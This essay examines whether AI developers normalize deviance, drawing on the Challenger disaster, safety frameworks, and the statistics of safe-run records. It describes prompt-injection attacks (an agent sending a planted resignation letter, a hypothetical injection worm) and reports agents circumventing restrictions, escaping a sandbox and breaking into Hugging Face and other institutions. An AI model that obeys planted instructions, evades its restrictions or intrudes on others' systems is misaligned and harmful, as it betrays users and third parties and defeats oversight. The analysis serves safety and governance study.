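A developer's own safety framework is the most natural baseline, because Vaughan's theory is about groups that depart from their own standards. A developer would clearly deviate if it skipped a required test or released a model past one of the framework's capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, without the matching safeguards. But frameworks cover only the most serious risks. A chatbot that makes up someone's birthday or an agent that tampers with a coding test doesn't cross any threshold. A jailbreak counts as a deviation only where the framework requires safeguards that can withstand misuse, so the same weakness could be a violation if it lets users get answers about pathogens but not if it lets them get answers about picking locks.

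An AI company writes the standard that its own releases must meet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis that the regulator nominally oversaw.

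California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, developers decide most of the framework's content and may change it as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Releasing a model without a required safeguard could therefore be unlawful under the old framework but lawful under a revised one that dropped the requirement. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so most everyday flaws fall outside it.

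The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to holding back any model that does not meet them. A signatory that released such a model anyway would depart from a standard set before anyone saw the results, much as NASA did with the O-rings. The developers still choose the criteria, though. The code also makes comparison with older models part of the legal standard, because it drops its requirement for independent outside evaluation of a given risk when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.

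### Rules for model behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave in ordinary use. Both call for honesty, and under both, a model should treat instructions it finds in a web page or an email as information rather than orders. A model deviates from these standards if it confidently states something false or obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

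Both companies acknowledge that their models do not fully match the description, so readers cannot tell from the rules alone whether a developer's standards are rising or falling. An engineering drawing specifies how far a finished part may deviate from each dimension, but rules for model behaviour generally lack such tolerances. When Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, readers could see that the model had moved away from the rule, but the constitution does not specify how much deviation is acceptable.

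### The previous model

Developers constantly compare a model with its predecessor, which gives them a numerical baseline. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, for example, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By this baseline, a release deviates if it does worse than the model before it. OpenAI's o3 would be a deviation because it hallucinated more often than the older o1.

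If reviewers judge each model against the previous one, the first model sets the standard, however bad it was, and small declines add up. If each model is allowed to be 5% worse than the last because nobody would notice the difference, the twelfth successor could be about 80% worse than the original. NASA's reviewers used this kind of baseline in 1985, when they judged new O-ring erosion against erosion they had already accepted. Failure rates also don't reflect how much people use a model. If the rate halves while agents take ten times as many actions, the number of failures rises fivefold.

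### Standards from older fields

Older engineering fields have limits that no single company sets. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Such limits don't always prevent drift. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing gradually gave the 737 MAX's flight-control software more authority to push the aircraft's nose down and made the software depend on a single sensor. Each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. Still, a fixed limit lets an outsider recognize a departure, since aviation engineers know why depending on one sensor is wrong.

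Aviation's figure does not transfer easily to AI. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers search for the inputs that make a model fail, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use is a poor predictor of the failure rate under attack. Barkett and colleagues also concede that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. Developers can also answer that a chatbot is not an airliner and that they never adopted aviation's rules.

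That answer is much weaker for a standard borrowed from computer security, because a language model is software and developers sell it to be connected to other software.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material a model reads, such as a web page, and the model obeys it as if the user had written it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from tests of the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

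Computer security already had a rule that untrusted input must not control a program. Its best-known application is to SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so an attacker can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as data. Some sites still make this mistake, but security engineers class it as a bug to fix, even if it is rarely exploited.

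Language models have no equivalent separation, because they receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan argued in a January 2026 essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, that developers can block particular attacks once they discover them but cannot build a general safeguard with today's models. They did not know whether anyone could build an immune model while trusted and untrusted text share a channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, which describes these attacks as a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

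The missing-norm objection therefore fails for prompt injection. The security profession already had a rule, with zero tolerance for violations. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a version of it into their rules for model behaviour, and both release agents that they know sometimes break it.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specializes in such attacks, argued in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, that AI vendors are normalizing deviance. Willison (2025) endorsed the essay and quoted its main steps in a piece with the same title. In Rehberger's account, vendors treat a model's output as reliable, although the model does not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. They let this output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or skip human oversight. Rehberger writes that they "confuse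 the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Willison had long wondered whether anyone would care about the problem before an attack caused real economic harm. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast in January that coding agent security would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year. He observed that many people, himself included, gave these agents almost unrestricted access to their computers and relaxed a little more each time nothing went wrong. The worst case he imagined was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims maintain. He also admitted that he had made a similar prediction every six months and none had come true.

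The forecast of a disaster seems to have failed again. In late November Willison (2026) posted an index to a podcast interview with a segment titled "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". The failed forecasts count against the idea that a disaster was close. They do not show whether vendors departed from the security rule, which depends on what the vendors accepted and not on what happened afterwards.

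The vendors' best reply is that they disclose the risk and keep adding safeguards. In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also described an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success. The attacker simulates how the agent would respond to an injection and revises the injection before trying it for real. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow instructions and review what it asks them to confirm.

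Rehberger's description fits OpenAI poorly on this point, because a company that looks this hard for attacks is not treating their absence as proof of security. But in the same post, OpenAI replaces the old standard with a softer one. It compares prompt injection to online scams and says its goal is an agent that users can trust like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Even competent colleagues sometimes fall for scams, so by this standard a good product will have occasional lapses, whereas under the security rule a successful injection shows that the product is defective. The Decoder objected in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* that people can learn to resist scams but only OpenAI can fix its model, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users or suggests that such failures are acceptable.

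Anthropic chose a different human standard for Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code used to ask users to approve individual actions by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its plans, so an automated classifier now checks the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company had tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

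The average user turned out to be a low standard. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but that probably doesn't explain all of the large gap between them and auto mode. The result also casts doubt on OpenAI's advice to rely on confirmation requests, although a prompt to send an email may be easier to judge than a line of code.

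Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well models resist prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding agent. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which suggests that most of the resistance came from the models rather than auto mode. The attackers had tuned their methods against an older Claude model, so the tests do not show how well the newer models would resist attacks tuned against them.

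Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Later that month Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode that was not prompt injection in the classic sense.

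Whether Anthropic deviated from a standard depends on the baseline. Anthropic removed a safeguard relative to a rule that a person approves each risky action, but it added one relative to what people were doing, and its data suggest that users are safer as a result. But the practice it used for comparison had itself grown lax. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. These users fit Rehberger's account better than the vendors do.

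Security specialists have proposed a rule that developers and their customers could keep. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes an NCSC specialist as saying that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The software engineer who blogs as aphyr writes that nobody should connect these models to safety-critical systems, especially with untrusted input. In June 2026, Willison was impressed that participants in a public challenge had sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant without extracting its secret, but he still would not recommend a production system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. This rule limits what a model may control, so it can apply even to a model that nobody knows how to make immune to prompt injection. It works as a baseline only if the system's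 owner decides beforehand how much damage is tolerable.

### When practice becomes the standard

Anthropic's use of the average user as a yardstick is an example of what Barkett and colleagues consider normal for a young technology. Older industries built up their norms over decades, often after accidents. AI developers write their norms while they deploy, and in the meantime "industry practice becomes the baseline", even when that practice would count as deviant under a mature standard. An organization can then complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because its own practice has shaped the rules it follows.

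The Challenger case supports part of this argument. Vaughan found that the shuttle's engineers and managers followed NASA's rules, so following rules is not evidence against drift. But the damage they accepted under those rules contradicted their own earlier prediction, and Vaughan could trace the change because that prediction was still in the files.

Without some earlier standard, however, there is no deviance to normalize. If a field's only norm from the start was its own practice, that practice violated nothing. The field may still be very dangerous, perhaps more so than NASA was, but its fault is that it never set a limit. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the public evidence on AI developers is consistent both with normalization and with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

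These tests leave a narrower definition of deviance than the popular one. A release deviates when the developer knowingly accepts a flaw that breaks a safety standard. The developer must have adopted that standard, or the law must have imposed it, before the results were in, and it must be specific enough for a model to fail. Hallucination alone does not qualify, and even o3's higher rate would qualify only if OpenAI had set a maximum beforehand. Releasing an agent that follows planted instructions does qualify if its developer had already prohibited that in writing. Such a release waives the standard, which may be justified, but the deviance becomes normal when the developer treats the result it accepted as the standard for the next release.

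## When is it rational to release a flawed model and fix it later?

Breaking a safety standard is sometimes justified. A developer that waited for a model with no jailbreaks or hallucinations might never release one, leaving its users with nothing. Developers also argue that they find and fix many flaws by releasing models. OpenAI has made this case most fully, in posts published between 2022 and 2026. Its argument has four premises: AI improves continuously, laboratory tests miss failures that real use reveals, society needs time to adapt, and lessons from one model carry over to the next.

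### Continuous progress and the GPT-2 precedent

The first premise comes from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at all mental work, to arrive in a single leap. Developers facing such a leap could only practise for it, by treating each existing system with more caution than its abilities seemed to call for. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, deployment helps safety because developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already argued in February 2023 that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right".

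OpenAI's example of the older approach was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before lapsing into non sequiturs, but OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of malicious use. The 2025 post attributes this "outsized caution" to the belief in a sudden leap. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quoted an apparently earlier wording that called the caution "disproportionate".

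Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 release, rejected this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports him saying that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a leap. The sequence of events supports him. OpenAI demonstrated the model to some news outlets, later released a partial version, and released the full model months after that, so GPT-2 looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than an alternative to it.

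GPT-2 turning out to be harmless doesn't make the delay a mistake either, just as a crew's safe return doesn't show that a shuttle launch was safe. As thezvi points out, critics wanted the whole model published at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. OpenAI could end a delay at any time, but it could not have recalled the published copies if its fears had proved right.

Brundage's larger worry was that the post put the burden of proof on people who raised concerns, treating those concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Thiokol's Robert Lund described a similar reversal on the night before the Challenger launch, when his engineers had to prove that the motor would fail.

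Continuous progress is also less reassuring than it sounds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* notes that forecasters call progress "continuous" when it follows the existing trend, however steep that trend is. OpenAI itself expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would fit that pattern.

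The company's chief scientist has since given him more reason to doubt it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expected the next few years on the current path to bring capability jumps at least as large as earlier ones. Safety depends on how much a model changes between releases compared with how much its developer has learned in the meantime, and a smooth curve on a graph is not enough to determine that.

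### What real use reveals

The second premise has the best evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because the company cannot predict every way people will use or abuse its products.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, which outside developers began using in 2020, is a good example. The company had worried most about influence operations, in which someone uses a model to mass-produce political disinformation, and it capped the length of the model's output partly for this reason. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company later stopped hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A pilot study found that the length limits had little effect on policy violations.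 OpenAI had designed some of its defences for the wrong kind of misuse, and it learned this only from how people used the model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the company let a limited number of its staff use, under monitoring, a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models gave up when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, a behaviour OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. When it reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored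 limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is what iterative deployment should look like, although the rerun used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it could not show how the safeguards would handle new ones. But this case doesn't support releasing flawed models to the public, because OpenAI found the problem while a small group of its own employees was using the model, and it could cut off their access at once. thezvi calls this "closed" iteration and argues that a developer can responsibly be much bolder with it than with open iteration, because the developer has better options when something goes wrong. Real use reveals failures, but a developer can often get much of that information from a restricted group first.

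Experience with GPT-3 suggests that some failures appear only when a model has millions of users. Closed testing can also cause harm outside the company. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

### Adaptation and transfer

OpenAI's third premise, as it argued in 2023, is that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". People who have used a chatbot probably do discuss it more sensibly than people who have only read predictions.

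Releases can also shorten the time they are supposed to give society to adapt. thezvi describes ChatGPT as a starting gun that massively increased use of AI and spending on it, and brought OpenAI capital and attention. If a release makes competitors hurry, society experiences each system earlier but has less time before the next. Some adaptation is also unhealthy. The Claude Code testers who approved more dangerous commands as their sessions went on were adapting by paying less attention. OpenAI needs people to get better at handling the risk, but people who have merely grown used to it may handle it worse.

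The fourth premise, that lessons transfer, is partly true. Training on human feedback made early assistants more useful and less harmful, and developers kept building on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it acts more as people intend.

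But even the 2025 post concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Pachocki explains that more capable models end up in situations increasingly unlike their training, and researchers have no satisfactory theory of which learned values will carry over. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. Methods of supervision can also become less effective. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

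### Conditions for sound trial and error

These premises justify learning from release for some failures but not others. Trial and error is sound when each failure does limited, reversible harm, someone notices the failure, the developer can correct the cause, and the correction arrives before the stakes rise.

A simple formula connects these conditions. Suppose a flaw causes *r* failures a day, each doing harm *h*. If the developer takes *D* days to notice the flaw and *F* days to fix it, the total harm is *rh*(*D* + *F*). Iterative deployment works when this total is small compared with what the developer learns. *D* has no limit if nobody notices the flaw, and *F* has no limit if the developer doesn't understand the cause. If capability or use is growing quickly, *r* and *h* rise while the developer is still working on a fix. If one failure could do irreparable damage on a huge scale,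 even a quick fix comes too late.

It is usually rational to release a model that gets some recipes wrong and fix it later. If a chatbot gives the wrong oven temperature, the cook loses a cake and can see that something went wrong. OpenAI has used answers that people flagged as incorrect to improve later models, and repeated errors of this kind don't become more harmful. But bad advice about preserving food at home could poison a family, who might never connect the illness with the chatbot. A developer can therefore tolerate ordinary cooking errors but should test for the dangerous ones before release.

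A chatbot that encourages a delusion is a harder case. The harm may be confined to one person and those close to them, but it is irreversible if it ends in violence or suicide. The usual way of noticing errors also fails, because a user who believes the delusion has no reason to report the answer and may rate it highly. Training on those ratings could make the next model encourage delusions more often.

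The delay does more harm when more people use the model. Suppose one conversation in a million goes wrong in this way and a service handles 100 million conversations a day. If the developer takes 30 days to notice the problem and 10 to fix it, about 4,000 such conversations will have occurred. The developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, an advantage over a manufacturer that has to recall cars. But it can use that advantage only if it searches for these conversations, with clinicians' help, instead of waiting for complaints. Releasing such a model widely without that search would fail the test of noticing, even if the developer intended to fix every problem it found.

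An agent that breaks into another company's systems comes close to failing every condition. The victim never agreed to the experiment. Stolen data can't be made secret again, even if engineers can restore a damaged server, and the harm depends on what the agent happens to reach. Detection has proved slow and expensive. By early October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The company was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, as Bot Mutiny reported alongside *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

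Correcting the cause is difficult because, as Pachocki explains, training an agent out of one kind of intrusion may not stop another. He also describes models as becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, which raises the stakes. OpenAI can learn a great deal from such an incident, but that does not justify running the risk again. It would be sounder to let agents fail where they cannot reach anyone else's computers, and to strengthen that containment before testing a more capable model.

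### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people who would have used a better model to learn, write software or understand a medical problem. If a model's benefit to its users is *b* a month, a delay of *t* months loses them *bt*, and it is justified only if it reduces the expected harm by more than that. A delay in which the developer learns nothing reduces the harm very little. But a developer can make good use of a long delay, as OpenAI did when it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it.

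Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. Security teams need capable AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before attackers exploit them, and he thinks they have only a short time to do so. A developer that holds back its model does not stop others from building one, so holding back could leave defenders worse equipped. He adds that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

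The defensive argument is a good reason to give the model to defenders, but a weaker reason to sell it to everyone. In 2025 OpenAI listed intermediate options, such as limiting a risky model to trusted users or running it in constrained environments. After the break-in, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. He has a point, because a list of trusted users will leave out many small organizations that attackers would target. But wider access also helps more attackers, and its net benefit depends on whether defenders can repair weaknesses as quickly as a model finds them.

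### Resilience instead of prevention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case against holding AI back. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from people's decisions to adopt them. Even if methods advance quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, which would leave time to respond.

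They therefore recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. For instance, a hospital with good backups can survive an attack that destroys its records, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Resilience reduces *h*, the harm done by each failure, even if the developer didn't foresee the failure. It also protects against models whose developers take no precautions.

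Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic prevention depends on AI being a normal technology. If it is, they think governments that impose severe restrictions for fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence will make matters much worse. They expect AI's real harms to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. But if AI does become hard to control, a society that relied on recovering from harms may face one from which it cannot recover.

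The 2026 break-ins also show that slow adoption offers little protection when agents attack outside organizations from the developer's own systems, because those organizations can be harmed without adopting the agents. Resilience also shifts work onto others. If a developer releases a flawed agent and relies on everyone else's security to contain it, other organizations bear a risk that the developer chose. That doesn't make resilience a bad policy. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* treats it as a complement to technical alignment work, which is easier to defend than treating it as a substitute for care before release.

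### Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models and helped draft the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. He resigned and attacked iterative deployment in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (October 3, 2026). "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

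Robinson granted that OpenAI had thrived by looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. But he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (TechCrunch, quoted in Bot Mutiny). The first claim is true almost by definition, since nobody can learn from errors that never happen, and it applies even when failures do little harm. His argument therefore depends on the second claim. If each new model fails half as often as the last but each failure does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by half.

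He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. OpenAI's 2025 post had already cited aerospace and nuclear power as models for layering defences so that an incident would occur only if all of them failed. Yet Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. He also described staff as too rushed to consider big changes, and he thought that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company.

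The comparison with older industries has a weakness, because engineers know far more about how a reactor works than anyone knows about how a language model will behave. Borrowing the nuclear industry's procedures will not supply the missing knowledge. Robinson seems to have recognized this. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, he also proposed that developers delay building markedly stronger systems until a new science can ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

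OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. He said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and listed work on securing test environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, expanding outside evaluation and detecting worrying behaviour earlier.

OpenAI's recent conduct gives this reply some weight. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in late September the company again paused training of its most advanced models. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". thezvi had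 argued that iterative deployment is great only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop, and OpenAI did stop. The training pauses came after agents had already gone out of bounds, which is the pattern Robinson describes. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company acted on its researchers' concerns before releasing the model to the public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the approach again in November. He called the break-ins learning experiences and said the only known way to make the technology safe was to confront reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). The two sides disagree over whether researchers can learn enough from existing models, in contained settings, before they build stronger ones. Neither side thinks theory alone will make AI safe. OpenAI has long held that its best safety work comes from its most capable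 models, and Pachocki cites training on human feedback and monitoring written reasoning as advances that grew out of general AI progress. But he also believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, which puts him closer to Robinson than he appears in the public argument.

In 2023, OpenAI promised to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted, but it did not specify what would count as a shift. Without a threshold set in advance, OpenAI can describe each larger failure as another lesson, and outsiders cannot show that the condition for changing its plans has been met.

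## How much safety does a run of releases without disaster prove?

Outsiders need an estimate of the risk to judge whether a developer has crossed a safety threshold, and the easiest evidence to find is usually its record so far. NASA's record looked good before Challenger, with 24 shuttle flights and no crew lost. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much risk such a record rules out, and for 24 flights the answer is very little.

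### Twenty-four safe flights

Suppose every flight has the same independent probability *p* of disaster. The chance that *n* flights all return safely is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A higher *p* makes a clean run less likely, and by convention statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. For 24 safe flights, solving (1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7%. This 95% upper bound is the highest risk consistent with the record by this standard, not an estimate of the actual risk. A shuttle that dangerous would have a 95% chance of at least one disaster in 24 flights.

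A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 24 flights this gives 12.5%, which is slightly too high, but the approximation improves as the run gets longer. By the same rule, showing that a risk is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure.

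*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights before the loss of Challenger gave little reason to prefer either figure. They had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if the managers were right, a ratio of only 1.27 to 1 in the managers' favour. Someone who had considered the two figures equally likely before the first flight should have been 56% confident in the managers' figure after the twenty-fourth. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure, so it moved the odds to nearly 800 to 1 in the engineers' favour.

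NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to demonstrate a risk of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone. At the shuttle's average of five flights a year, that would have taken 60,000 years.

Other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, or 1 in 25 for a shuttle, which has two boosters. At that risk, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 38% of the time, so the shuttle's record was weak evidence that its boosters were better than ordinary ones. NASA officials objected that the older rockets had carried no crew. Feynman pointed out that they refused to calculate reliability from past flights, yet cited their own history of mission success.

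A clean record also depends on what people count as a failure. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines, where many turbine blades had cracked in tests. The US aviation regulator treats a cracked blade as a failure. Some at NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed, even though the blades were the same. Feynman accepted that the engines might still be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them.

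### The flights left off the chart

NASA had much more evidence from its 24 flights than the crews' survival, including damaged O-rings. Some officials wrongly claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of a ring's radius. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack.

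Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed the O-ring data in a 1989 article. Their introduction, which Cherry reprints for statistics students in *Challenger*, describes the chart that people discussed the night before the launch. It plotted the seven flights with field-joint damage. The coldest flight (53°F) had three damaged rings, the warmest (75°F) had two, and the other five had one each. The points formed a U, and the participants concluded that the flight history contained no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry speculates that they might have read the chart correctly if the warmest flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

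To work out how the chance of damage changed with temperature, one needs the flights without damage as well as those with it. Whoever drew the chart had left out the undamaged flights because they seemed to contribute no information about temperature. On a chart of damaged flights alone, the damage rate is 100% at every temperature, so the chart can show how bad the damage was but not how likely it was at a given temperature.

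The missing flights all took off in warm weather. Including them produces the contrast that the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported between the four coldest flights, which all had damage, and the warm flights, most of which had none. But the commission's count of 20 warm flights evidently includes the fourth shuttle mission. NASA lost that mission's boosters at sea, according to the flight table in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, so nobody knows whether their rings were damaged. Of the other 19 warm flights, three had damage.

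If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 23 with recovered boosters. The chance that the four coldest flights would all be damaged is then 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the data. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which doesn't require a cutoff because it fits a smooth curve relating temperature to the probability of damage. They found a strong effect, and estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure to be at least 13% at 31°F, compared with at least 2% at 60°F.

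The National Academies' document shows how to build such an estimate, though only as an illustration. Its fitted curve gives the logarithm of the odds that a joint's primary ring will erode as 8.3 − 0.17*t*, where *t* is the temperature in Fahrenheit. At 31°F the probability is 95%, but the 90% interval is wide, from about 50% to 100%, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Gas had leaked past 29% of eroded primary rings, and had then eroded the secondary ring in 29% of those cases. Multiplying the three figures gives about 8% per joint. The chance that a joint fails is this figure multiplied by *A*, the unknown chance that an eroded secondary ring fails. With six field joints, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079*A*)^6. If *A* is one in four, the result is 11%, near the top of the document's 90% interval of 1% to 12%.

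These figures are close to the earlier bound of 11.7% only by coincidence. The bound was the highest average risk per shuttle flight consistent with the number of flights survived. The 11% and 13% are estimates of the risk on one cold morning, and analysts could have calculated them before the launch using data from earlier flights, which everyone had survived.

### From flights to conversations

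AI developers have far longer runs than NASA did. If people use a model a billion times and a particular harm never occurs, the rule of three puts its rate below about 3 in a billion. This is strong evidence about that harm, from that model, under those conditions of use, but the estimate assumes someone would have recorded the harm.

If the developer's monitoring catches only a share *d* of such harms, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). That share can be small. For example, users who come to believe a chatbot's delusions rarely report them. If monitoring catches 1% of harms, a billion uses with no detected harm are compatible with as many as 300 actual harms per billion uses. If there is no monitoring, *d* is zero and the record is no evidence of safety.

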